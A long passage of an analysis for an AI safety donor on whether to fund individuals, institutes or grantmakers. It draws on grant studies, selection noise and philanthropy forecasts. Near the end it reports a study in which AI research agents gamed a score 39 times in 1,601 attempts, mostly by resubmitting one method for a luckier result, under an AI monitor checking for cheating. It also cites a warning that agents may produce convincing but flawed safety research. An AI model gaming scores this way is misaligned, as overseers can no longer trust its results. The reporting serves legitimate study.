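American results are a little more encouraging about output. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applicants to the National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A training grant led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Their companion study, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), found that much larger research grants, worth about $1.7 million each, also led to about one extra paper in five years,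 an increase of only 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that established scientists who lose one grant can usually find another.

An alignment newcomer is more like the postdoctoral trainees, with a short record and few other sources of money. Some evidence suggests that such grants also keep people in research. The NBER Digest's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018) summarises a study of the same American training programme, which concluded that the programme had increased the number of scientists doing research funded by the institutes.

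*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a large American grant with 623 who narrowly missed. The near misses received less money in the first five years, yet those who stayed in the grant system published as many papers over the next decade, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

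But a near miss also raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the system by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, the survivors would look better even if they had learned nothing from failure. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners until the two groups had shrunk equally, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. The near misses still did better, so the researchers concluded that an early setback seems to improve the work of people who persevere.

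Even so, a funder shouldn't turn people down for their own good. Suppose 70 of every 100 narrow winners stayed in the system, compared with 57 of every 100 near misses. If those who stayed published equally often, the two groups would produce almost the same number of highly cited papers, because the better record of the near misses who stayed would only make up for the larger number who left. Some of those who left may have done good research elsewhere, but the others lost the careers they had trained for.

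More recent findings match the Dutch study's main result. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 finalists for British medical research awards, half of whom won. They gave more weight to losers who resembled winners, instead of using a cut-off. This weighting can't correct for promise that reviewers saw but the data don't show. Winners later raised more money, but overall they didn't publish more or get cited more. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, while men showed no such gain. In interviews, women stressed the value of protected time, and 14 of the 24 interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award. In Russia, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on output either.

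The studies agree more about careers than about research. A first grant makes people more likely to keep applying for grants and to win again, but estimates of its effect on their work range from nothing to one extra paper. The effect on careers may be larger in alignment, because a rejected scientist may still have a university post in which to do research, whereas a rejected engineer may go back to a technology company and do none. Since a grant may have no effect on people's work, those who remain in a funding system are not proof that it chose well or helped them.

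### Running the comparison in alignment

MATS could try this with its own applicants. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list, and those who never got in from the list would be a natural comparison group. But each mentor ranks their own applicants, so the programme has many small cut-offs instead of one. People also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the applicants for that round had applied before, so some people who narrowly miss out one year become fellows the next. The study would have to keep them in their original group, which would make the programme's effect look smaller than it is.

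Sample size is a bigger difficulty. If 80% of fellows and 65% of near misses ended up in the field, a study would need nearly 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. MATS would have to combine several rounds, and smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

A worker at ML4Good raised the deeper objection that a near-miss comparison shows nothing about the best participants. In a typical group of 15, they expected the top three to achieve more than the other twelve combined. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points could be true. A programme that brings one future founder into the field a year early might justify its whole budget, and no comparison at the cut-off would detect that. A donor could still use the comparison to decide whether to pay for a 16th place.

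The LTFF's records could be even more useful, because its managers raised their scoring threshold to 2.9 in 2023. An application that scored 2.7 would have won a grant before the change but not after it. Three years have passed, which is long enough to see which applicants from each period still work on alignment, and much of that information is on public profiles. The two groups applied at different times, so a change in the job market could explain some of the difference between them, but comparing applicants who scored well above the threshold in both periods would show how large that change was.

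The result would let donors estimate the cost of adding one researcher to the field. If a $40,000 stipend makes someone 20 percentage points more likely to be in the field three years later, each added researcher costs $200,000, which is less than MIRI spends on one employee in a year. The donor's $500,000 would add two or three people. If the difference is only five points, each added researcher costs $800,000, and the donor would do better to judge stipends by the research they pay for.

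## How well funders can pick researchers

If most researchers are about equally useful, a donor can choose between stipends and institutes mainly on cost. If a few people produce most of the value, finding them matters more, and funding individuals is worthwhile only if the funder can recognise them or if grants are cheap enough to fund many applicants and include some of them.

### Choosing from a hundred applicants

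Suppose 100 people apply for grants of $50,000. Five are outstanding and would each produce 20 units of useful work, while the others would produce one unit each. The funder scores each applicant based only on the application and perhaps a short call. Outstanding applicants score one standard deviation higher on average, but the scores overlap because some of them write dull applications and some of the other applicants interview well.

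On average, the ten highest scorers will include 1.8 of the outstanding people, and the top 40 will include 3.8. There is roughly one chance in ten that none of the top ten is outstanding. Ten grants cost $500,000 and produce about 44 units, or 4.4 each. Forty grants cost $2 million and produce about 112 units, so the extra 30 add only 2.3 units each.

The results depend on how well the score separates the two groups:

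| Gap between average scores | Outstanding people in top 10 | Outstanding people in top 40 | Units per grant, top 10 | Units per grant, next 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half a standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| One standard deviation | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two standard deviations | 3.5 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Perfect scores | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 1.0 |

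A funder who picks well should therefore make fewer grants. If $50,000 would produce two units at an institute, the next 30 grants are worth making as a group when the gap is one standard deviation, but not when it is two.

The donor with $500,000 could also make 40 grants of $12,500. At $80,000 a year, each would pay for less than two months of work. The donor would reach 3.8 outstanding people but get only seven months of work from them, compared with 13 months from the 1.8 outstanding people in the top ten. Grants this small make sense only as a way to find good researchers, and only if someone is ready to keep funding those who do well.

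### Judging newcomers

Nobody has measured this gap for alignment funders. Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, argues that it is probably small for newcomers. Reviewers have little information and little time. In the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI PhD programme, for instance, they were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Grades and publications are easy to see but predict research success only weakly. Motivation, project management and a sense of which problems are important matter more, but are hard to detect in someone who has barely started.

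Chan's own career is one example. In 2015 a workshop organiser told Chan, who knew little mathematics, that they were probably not good enough at the subject to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI rejected Chan for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. Chan later worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who now runs METR, had an unsuccessful research internship. She later had a fixed-term job at an AI company, which declined to extend her contract and offered her a junior operations post instead.

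These cases show that evaluators sometimes reject good people. They don't show how often, because Chan was writing to encourage discouraged applicants and didn't collect examples of rejections that were probably right.

The most specific figures, cited in the 2026 audit of talent programmes, come from an anonymous addendum that a senior researcher sent to Chan. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking them up online. For 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they met the researcher, the average rating changed by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

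The average change shows only that the researcher's overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. If half the ratings had risen by two points and half had fallen by two, the average change would have been zero, even though every first rating was off by two points.

The standard deviation is more informative, but it needs a comparison. Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so a change of 1.37 points covers nearly half the range the researcher normally used. If the early and late ratings had the same standard deviation, σ, and a correlation of ρ, then

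1.37² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The correlation is only 0.06 if σ is 1, which would make the first impression almost useless as a guide, but it rises to 0.58 if σ is 1.5, which would make it useful. The researcher gave only the rough range of the ratings, and both values of σ are plausible, so we can't tell from these figures how well first impressions predicted later ones.

They also probably make the researcher's judgement look better than it was, because the early ratings are guesses made years later by someone who may already have known how some of these people had turned out. The later ratings are one person's opinion, not a measure of anyone's research.

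The results at the top of the list are more worrying for a funder. The researcher had first judged the two people who now seemed most promising to be "somewhat above average" and "below average". The highest first ratings mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. A fund that backed the ten people who made the best first impressions would almost certainly have missed one of those two, and perhaps both.

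The auditor concluded that rankings are informative over a wide range but close to random near the cut-off. That is plausible, and comparisons between applicants who narrowly won and narrowly missed funding depend on it. But the figures describe single meetings, and a funder who also reads past work and calls references should do better.

*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* similarly reports that after two years, the organisers of the student group's introductory fellowship had found no evidence that their interview scores predicted which fellows would become most engaged. However, engagement in a student group is very different from research ability, and the organisers couldn't usefully compare fellows with the applicants they had rejected. They responded by admitting everyone they interviewed, which would let them test the scores more fully.

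### Judging proposals

Experts also disagree about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, taking about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

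Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the scores from the two researchers in the other pair. The preference matched the scores 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than chance, and 49% of the time overall after discussion. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. It rose to 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points, but fewer than 20 comparisons met all these conditions.

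About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. A funder can reduce such mistakes by spending more time. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. More reading won't necessarily resolve these, and a donor who hires an evaluator is partly choosing which of these views will guide the funding.

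The experiment probably understates how well funders can choose. One AI system wrote all the proposals, and the researchers running the study had already filtered out the weaker ones, so the judges had to separate proposals of fairly similar quality. Real applications vary more, and funders can also consider who is applying. However, agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, since ten researchers who trained in the same places may agree on a proposal that produces nothing useful.

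AI models did worse than the experts. On 92 comparisons chosen because one researcher had a clear and confident preference, Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to chance. Some changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Funders can use AI to summarise applications or find earlier work, but on this evidence they shouldn't let it choose between two good proposals.

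### When one manager is enthusiastic

A committee has to turn several noisy opinions into one decision. In 2019 the LTFF's managers combined independent votes with discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). They later leaned towards projects that one manager loved and the others felt neutral about.

A $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering the field, shows how this worked. Zhang and colleagues report that the manager who investigated the grant strongly supported it. Two others who examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. They worried that the group was running too many projects, and that mediocre websites would give newcomers a worse impression of the field. Habryka was not excited by any single project but had heard from many people the group had helped. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

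Whether this is a good rule depends on why the enthusiast likes the project. If all the managers know equally little and their errors are random, they should average their scores, because the highest score often comes from the largest error. If each of six managers has a 5% chance of strongly favoring a bad project, the chance that at least one does is 26%. But if one manager knows the subject and the rest are guessing, averaging throws away the best information they have. The 68% agreement in *TASTE* gives some support for trusting confident people who have first argued the case with someone else.

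The rule is more dangerous for projects that could do harm, because a single mistaken enthusiast may be enough to get one funded. For such projects, a strong objection should probably count at least as much as strong support.

### Applicants other funders have declined

A small donor may see mostly applicants whom larger funders have turned down. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants deserve funding, and a large fund accepts 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It makes 24 grants, of which 16 are good, and declines 76 people, of whom four deserve funding. If an equally skilled donor then chooses from those 76, about 31% of the donor's grants will be good, compared with 67% of the large fund's. The donor does worse because of adverse selection, which means that the remaining applicants are weaker, on average, than the original pool.

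The calculation assumes that the donor and the fund make independent mistakes. If both read the same CVs and plans, the donor will probably overlook the same four people.

Larger funders may also know things that aren't in the application. One LTFF manager has published anonymised examples of promising-sounding projects that the LTFF or another large funder declined. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in a neighbouring field said was already common. Some applicants had produced nothing with earlier grants and hadn't explained why, and more had produced mediocre results. In other cases the manager found reasons to doubt an applicant's integrity. Some donors had paid for projects that the LTFF had already rejected, because they were sure it would fund them, only more slowly.

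Funds rarely publish such reasons. Doing so could expose private information, discourage people from applying, and lead other funders to copy a judgement that might be wrong. A donor can ask applicants which other funders have considered them and ask for permission to contact those funders.

However, a project that is refused isn't necessarily bad. The LTFF turned down Byrnes, and in 2023 it lacked the money for many projects its managers liked. In one of the anonymised examples, the manager hesitated over minor warning signs while another funder funded the project without the same checks. As far as the manager could later tell, none of the worries came true.

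Another funder replied that early-stage donors should worry more about missing a great success than about funding duds. Suppose one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four each do 100 units of harm, and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of net good. But if two each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding all of them does 1,000 units of net harm. The argument for light screening therefore depends on the worst projects doing much less harm than the best ones do good, which is a risky assumption for research that might speed up AI.

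### Part-time and full-time grantmakers

The Long-Term Future Fund relied mainly on part-time managers, who stayed close to the work they funded. The fund said in its closing announcement that full-time grantmakers find it hard to back promising but unfashionable ideas. They may also find it harder to change course because they have made commitments to the people they fund.

Habryka goes further and says that grantmaking doesn't benefit from specialisation at all, in a conversation published by Chen, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He thinks Coefficient Giving used to stay on track because many of its staff also did research and published their ideas, and that it has since stopped doing this.

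Full-time staff have advantages too. They can process many small applications, work closely with the people who handle contracts, and remember what an applicant promised last year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses part-time evaluators called recommenders, has trouble keeping track of past promises. One of its 2026 recommenders complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year, and that recommenders lack information professional grantmakers have.

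They also lack time. The fund asked each recommender for about 30 hours and had about 200 applications, or nine minutes per application. The critic read none of them in full. The organiser replied that recommenders only had to skim all 200 and form opinions on 50, but spending just 36 minutes on each of those 50 would use up the 30 hours and leave no time for the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender four times and sometimes spent several times the allotted hours. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, though his overall view was still positive.

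Part-time evaluators are also more likely to have conflicts of interest, because researchers who judge their own field often know the applicants as friends, colleagues or rivals. Funders want these researchers in large part because they know the applicants. Habryka and the LTFF's managers were defending the way they already worked, and nobody has compared the results of grants chosen by part-time and full-time staff. A sensible fund would probably use both, with full-time staff keeping records and checking references, and working researchers judging the ideas.

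### The S-process

Habryka has built Lightcone Commons around part-time evaluators. It uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which he helped to develop for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The name comes from the software, which lets funders see where their money would go before they commit it. According to Lightcone Commons, a round works as follows:

1. Applicants explain what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and give some practical details. Staff give each application several initial ratings and label it by subject.
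2. Evaluators read the applications they feel able to judge. Each evaluator lists the order in which they would spend money, including when to stop funding one project and move to the next.
3. Funders make similar lists, but can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might give the first $200,000 to one evaluator's choices and then divide the rest between two others.
4. The software follows all the lists at once. When several people want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets.
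5. Funders look at the resulting grants and can change their lists or the amount they give, including to zero. The others can then respond, and the round ends when every funder approves.
6. Funders have two months to pay. The platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's version, recommenders draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving money to the project where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

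Suppose the donor brings $500,000 to Lightcone Commons and another funder brings $1.5 million. The donor wants a project to receive up to $150,000, and the other funder wants it to receive up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the donor pays $25,000 and the other funder pays $75,000. The donor then pays the last $50,000 alone. Without such a rule, each might wait for the other to pay.

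An evaluator could still try to save money by ranking a popular project low and leaving others to fund it. The funders decide last partly so that they can spot this and give that evaluator less. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system only in obvious ways.

Evaluators can share their notes, which should reduce adverse selection. Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons doesn't ask everyone to look at everything. Funders can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants to people who can't wait three months. If the trusted person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of that support refills the budget.

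The process doesn't make any one evaluator more accurate, however. The donor has to pick evaluators instead of researchers, which may be just as hard. Habryka suggests that donors who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours choosing one, compared with about 50 hours to choose projects directly. Evaluators get their 2% fee however the grants turn out, so they have a reason to be persuasive as well as right. Habryka selects the evaluators himself, except for those whom funders bring with them, and two of the first group, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are from MIRI.

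The lists can also fail to reflect what people think. The critic of the Survival and Flourishing Fund noticed that one experienced recommender's curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of the curves after the critic objected. A commenter who may have been that recommender said the figure had made more sense in context, but agreed with the criticism overall. Lightcone Commons planned to announce its first recommendations around 23 October 2026, so it is much too early to know whether it picks better researchers.

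### Whether institutes choose better

Institutes can interview candidates at length, set them trial tasks, and watch them work, so they should make fewer mistakes than a fund that reads a short application. Chan agrees that performance in a research job is a stronger signal than a rejected application, but doubts that it is very strong. The same person can do badly under one manager and well under another, or suit one kind of engineering but not another that sounds almost the same.

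Barnes had the same doubts as a manager, even after extended work trials. A manager choosing junior researchers needs to know how fast they will improve, which is harder to judge than what they can do now. Some of the people Barnes turned away had better technical skills than Barnes remembered having at their age. Others may have done well or badly partly because of how often they came to the office or how much attention Barnes gave them.

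Even an imperfect trial can help a lot. In the example with 100 applicants, the top ten include 1.8 outstanding people. Suppose an institute hires all ten for six months, then keeps 80% of the outstanding people and 20% of the others. It keeps about three people, and nearly half of them are outstanding, compared with 18% of the original ten.

A fund can do something similar by renewing only the best grants. Stipends end by themselves, so the fund doesn't have to dismiss anyone, whereas managers may put off firing a colleague they like. But the fund lacks the months of daily contact. If it relies on a final report and so renews 60% of the outstanding people and 30% of the others, about 31% of those it keeps will be outstanding. The institute picks better in this example, but at MIRI's average cost its trial is more than twice as expensive. A fund could pick better by paying an experienced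 researcher to talk to each grantee every week or two and advise on renewals.

Institutes also select for narrower purposes, so a manager who needs someone to build tests may be right to reject a theorist who would have done excellent work on a stipend. A donor who leaves the choice of researchers to an institute still has to choose the institute. The donor could learn more by asking how many people it has tried out in the past two years, how many it kept, and what became of the rest.

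## Whether money, supervisors or organisations are scarce

Even a funder who picks people well can waste money on something the field already has enough of. Suppose ten senior researchers can each supervise four newcomers, and 60 newcomers have six-month stipends. The 40 with a supervisor each do one unit of useful work, and the 20 without one each do a fifth of a unit. If the funder spends $480,000 on twelve more stipends, those newcomers will also lack supervisors and will add only 2.4 units. For about $465,000, at MIRI's average cost, the funder could employ four research managers for six months. If each manager takes over enough routine work that the senior researchers can supervise five more newcomers, all 20 unsupervised people get a supervisor, which adds 16 units.

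The ranking reverses if only 20 newcomers have stipends. The senior researchers then have 20 free places, so 12 more stipends add 12 units and the research managers add nothing. To choose between the two grants, the donor has to know what is in short supply, and people in the field disagree about that.

### Money

According to Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), grantmakers could for years fund every alignment project they found promising and still have money left. Training newcomers made sense because it used the spare money to produce more researchers. By July 2023, grantmakers were telling Wentworth that they had more good applications than they could pay for. He concluded that upskilling grants and recruitment now made much less sense.

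Wentworth was relaying casual conversations, but the LTFF's finances support his claim. Bergal reports that the fund had $992,871 in reserve that July, about one month's spending, and that its new standard would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) notes that by September the fund expected to fall $450,000 a month short. One commenter on Wentworth's post blamed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given money freely and drawn many people into the field before it collapsed.

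Other commenters thought the real shortage was of grant evaluators, and Open Philanthropy staff had said the same at a conference. One commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy gave more than $70 million to AI safety in 53 grants, while the LTFF gave about $5 million in 135. If a $10,000 grant takes nearly as much work as a $1 million one, a funder that is short of staff will make large grants, and individuals will run out of money before institutes do. But Open Philanthropy had also raised its standard for grants, citing a lack of money.

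Large institutes are no longer short of money, but grant evaluators still seem to be scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker who made the estimate, says promising opportunities go unfunded because grantmaking teams are so busy. If 60 people gave away $1 billion a year in grants of $42,000, the LTFF's average, each would have to make about 400 grants a year.

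EA Funds believes its new Transformative AI Fund could spend several times its initial $1 million well, though it said this while asking for donations. A donor who has time to assess small grants can therefore do work that large funders don't have time for.

### Supervisors

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described institutes that had the money to hire but nobody to supervise the new staff, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. These institutes look for candidates who can work independently from the start, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate than to publications or interviews. Newcomers can't easily get such a recommendation without a job or a fellowship.

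The report describes itself as a "synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and it doesn't give the number of the 23 who held each view. MATS chose the organisations. Someone who runs an institute will notice a shortage of supervisors more readily than a shortage of rival institutes, and an unfunded independent researcher might have given a different answer. Some of the larger institutes also had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Still, MATS has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of supervisors, since it trains the juniors whom institutes say they can't absorb.

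Żurek's review reaches a similar conclusion. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, the equivalent of 17 to 21 rounds of MATS's summer programme. The field had only about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025. If a third of them could supervise, each would have to take on 10 to 12 fellows a year.

The forecast comes from Żurek's own unpublished research, so nobody else can check it yet. It may also count some graduates more than once, because some people attend more than one programme. The review relies heavily on Teichman's interviews and other material from MATS, so it isn't independent evidence of a supervisor shortage. Żurek had been in the field for four months and warns readers about both weaknesses.

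Żurek observes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which is hard to explain by a lack of supervisors alone. They may have too few good applicants, or they may reject good ones because they can learn so little from a short application.

If supervisors are the main limit, the donor may not need to find more senior researchers. Żurek points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, so institutes could recruit managers from outside alignment. An experienced head of operations can also make it possible to hire several more researchers. Both are hard to find because institutes want people with management experience who also understand the field, and most candidates have only one of the two.

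### Organisations and founders

EA Funds disagrees that a shortage of people is the main problem. It argued in August 2026 that the field has many programmes for training people but too few organisations that can employ them, and that this will matter more as donations grow. Organisations take time to build, so someone has to start them before the donations arrive.

The argument relies on a forecast of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new giving for all causes. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, calculated it from three sources:

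- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a company value of $850 billion, its share is worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders own roughly 13% of their company and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At a company value of $900 billion, that comes to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too, and the company has matched many of those pledges. Ransohoff put this at $60 billion by adjusting someone else's estimate for the company's growth.

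These total $370 billion, and spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion. The upper figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% a year, which gives $111 billion. Ransohoff rounds this to about $100 billion.

The Anthropic part of the forecast looks reasonable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company said in October 2026 that about 20% of its shares would go to the public good. A quarter of that is for a new fund that Ransohoff couldn't have known about. The other 15% of the company would be worth $135 billion at Ransohoff's valuation, close to the $150 billion in the forecast.

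OpenAI's value is less certain. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the foundation's share at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company is worth $500 billion.

The spending rate matters most. The foundation pledged $1 billion over the year from March 2026 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*), but at Ransohoff's rate it would spend $22 billion. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that even the rich gave only 1 to 1.5% a year in earlier periods of great wealth, but thinks the forecast could also be far too low. That historical rate seems to describe all of a donor's wealth, whereas Ransohoff counts only money already set aside for charity, so 1% is probably too pessimistic. However, *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* warns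 that donors may break their pledges or leave the money in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for giving the money away.

| Assumption | New giving per year |
|---|---|
| Ransohoff's lower figure | $37 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's share is worth $130 billion | $28 billion |
| Anthropic's new fund also counts | $42 billion |
| Donors spend 1 to 1.5% a year | $3.7–5.6 billion |
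| Companies double in value and donors spend 15% | $111 billion |

Another widely quoted figure, $40 billion, adds no evidence. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, has used it, but the technology news site TNW traced it to Ransohoff.

Much of this money may go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that AI safety research will mostly stay inside the company, and that the new fund might, for example, help workers affected by AI. The fund still needs stockholders' approval, and Anthropic hasn't said who will run it. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for spending $50 billion a year on things like vaccines for poor countries.

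Suppose 5% of the new giving goes to AI safety. At Ransohoff's lower figure, that is $1.85 billion a year, enough to support 53 institutes at Redwood's new level of funding. If donors spend only 1% a year, AI safety would receive $185 million, enough for about five such institutes. The field would need many new organisations in the first case, but existing ones might absorb most of the money in the second. The timing is also uncertain, although Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

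Evidence that founders are scarce today is even weaker. Żurek found only anecdotes and general reasoning, and knew of no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage. There may be plenty of potential founders who lack support. But Żurek plausibly suggests that there could be a shortage because the field gives researchers as much status and pay as people who run organisations, with far less risk.

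Starting organisations can also make the shortage of supervisors worse. If a senior researcher who mentors five people leaves to found an institute, they may spend the first year raising money and hiring. The field gains an employer but loses five supervised places until the institute is running well.

More money could lower the quality of research. Asked what would happen if alignment had $100 billion a year, one commenter on Wentworth's post predicted that people with useless projects would enter the field, make up more than 90% of it, and then set the standards for everyone's grants. Cancer research has clinical trials to expose treatments that don't work, but alignment has no equally good test. Another commenter replied that alignment was still smaller than linguistics and a long way from that point. The first commenter's warning suggests that a donor who expects a great deal of money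 to enter the field should fund better evaluation as well as new institutes.

### Choosing a grant to fit the shortage

Each kind of shortage favours different grants:

| What is scarce | Institutes | Independent researchers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for a strong candidate the institute can't afford | Renew good researchers whose grants are ending | Mostly wait, because the field can't pay the people it has |
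| Supervisors | Pay for research managers or senior staff | Fund people who need little supervision, and pay some of them to mentor | Pay only if a mentor has agreed to help |
| Organisations | Fund new institutes before established ones | Fund people who may found an institute | Favour people who have managed teams elsewhere |

A donor can look for signs of each shortage rather than relying on a general account of the field. An institute with two years of reserves and several unfilled posts probably doesn't lack money. If an institute has money but recently turned down people it wanted to hire, the donor can ask who would have supervised them. If a fellowship leaves places empty, funding more places won't help until the fellowship finds better applicants or better ways to choose them.

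The scarce resource will vary across the field. A theorist on a stipend may need only money, while an institute that tests models may need a manager. Someone whose idea fits no existing institute may need a new institute.

### Small grants that lead to institutes

A grant to an individual can also lead to an institute. Someone spends six months testing an idea, finds that it needs more people, and uses the results to raise money for a team. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. Without one, many potential founders would have to spend months asking for money when they could have a secure job.

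EA Funds says the LTFF gave many successful organisations their first funding, but doesn't trace how any of them grew from a grant into an institute. The LTFF's early grant to Palisade Research is nearly such a case. Apollo Research is better documented, but it grew out of a MATS fellowship rather than a stipend for working alone.

Suppose one first grant in twenty leads to an institute that employs five researchers for three years. The donor's $500,000 would pay for twenty grants of $25,000, which would create one institute on average, with a 36% chance of creating none. That institute would provide 15 researcher-years, which would cost other funders about $3.5 million at MIRI's average cost per researcher-year.

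The small grants have added 15 years of research if the $3.5 million would otherwise have sat in a donor-advised fund. If it would have gone to another institute that produces equally good work, they have added little beyond what the twenty pilots achieved. So the case for finding founders is strongest if Ransohoff is right about the money, and quite weak if the field is about to run short of it again.

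The donor would also need to choose people by different criteria. A good founder has to recruit people, manage them and raise money, and an excellent researcher may be bad at all three or may not want to do any of it. A fund that had given stipends only to people who looked likely to start an organisation would have missed many good theorists.

### What AI does to the value of junior researchers

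AI may reduce the need for the junior staff whom institutes are struggling to supervise. The people MATS interviewed expected to want fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They also said that AI tools help experienced engineers most. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could do one kind of alignment research. They chose ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and assigned five agents to each. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and submitted the code to an AI monitor that looked for cheating. The agent then trained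 a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

Their best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Giving them a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

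The people had a much harder task, however. Each could submit an idea but couldn't test and improve it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

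The search was cheap, at about $4 an hour for an agent compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, while one human idea could cost up to $1,200. These figures leave out the cost of the chips used for training, and the agents used far more of those than the human researchers did. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

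The main limit is that the agents had a score to improve. Much alignment research has no such score, especially research on failures that nobody has seen yet. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents working on such problems could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then believe a system was safe when it wasn't. Researchers who can find these mistakes would become more valuable as agents produce more work.

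The field may need fewer junior researchers. If an institute employs people mainly to try variations of known training methods, AI agents can now do much of that work for a few dollars an hour. An upskilling grant that teaches this work pays for a skill that is losing value.

But the same agents might let one person do the work of a team. Suppose a project needs one researcher to choose the question and check the results, and four juniors to run experiments. If agents run the experiments, the five people could carry out five projects instead of one, as long as each of them can choose good questions and check the results. If only one of the four juniors can, the group will carry out two projects and three people will have little to do.

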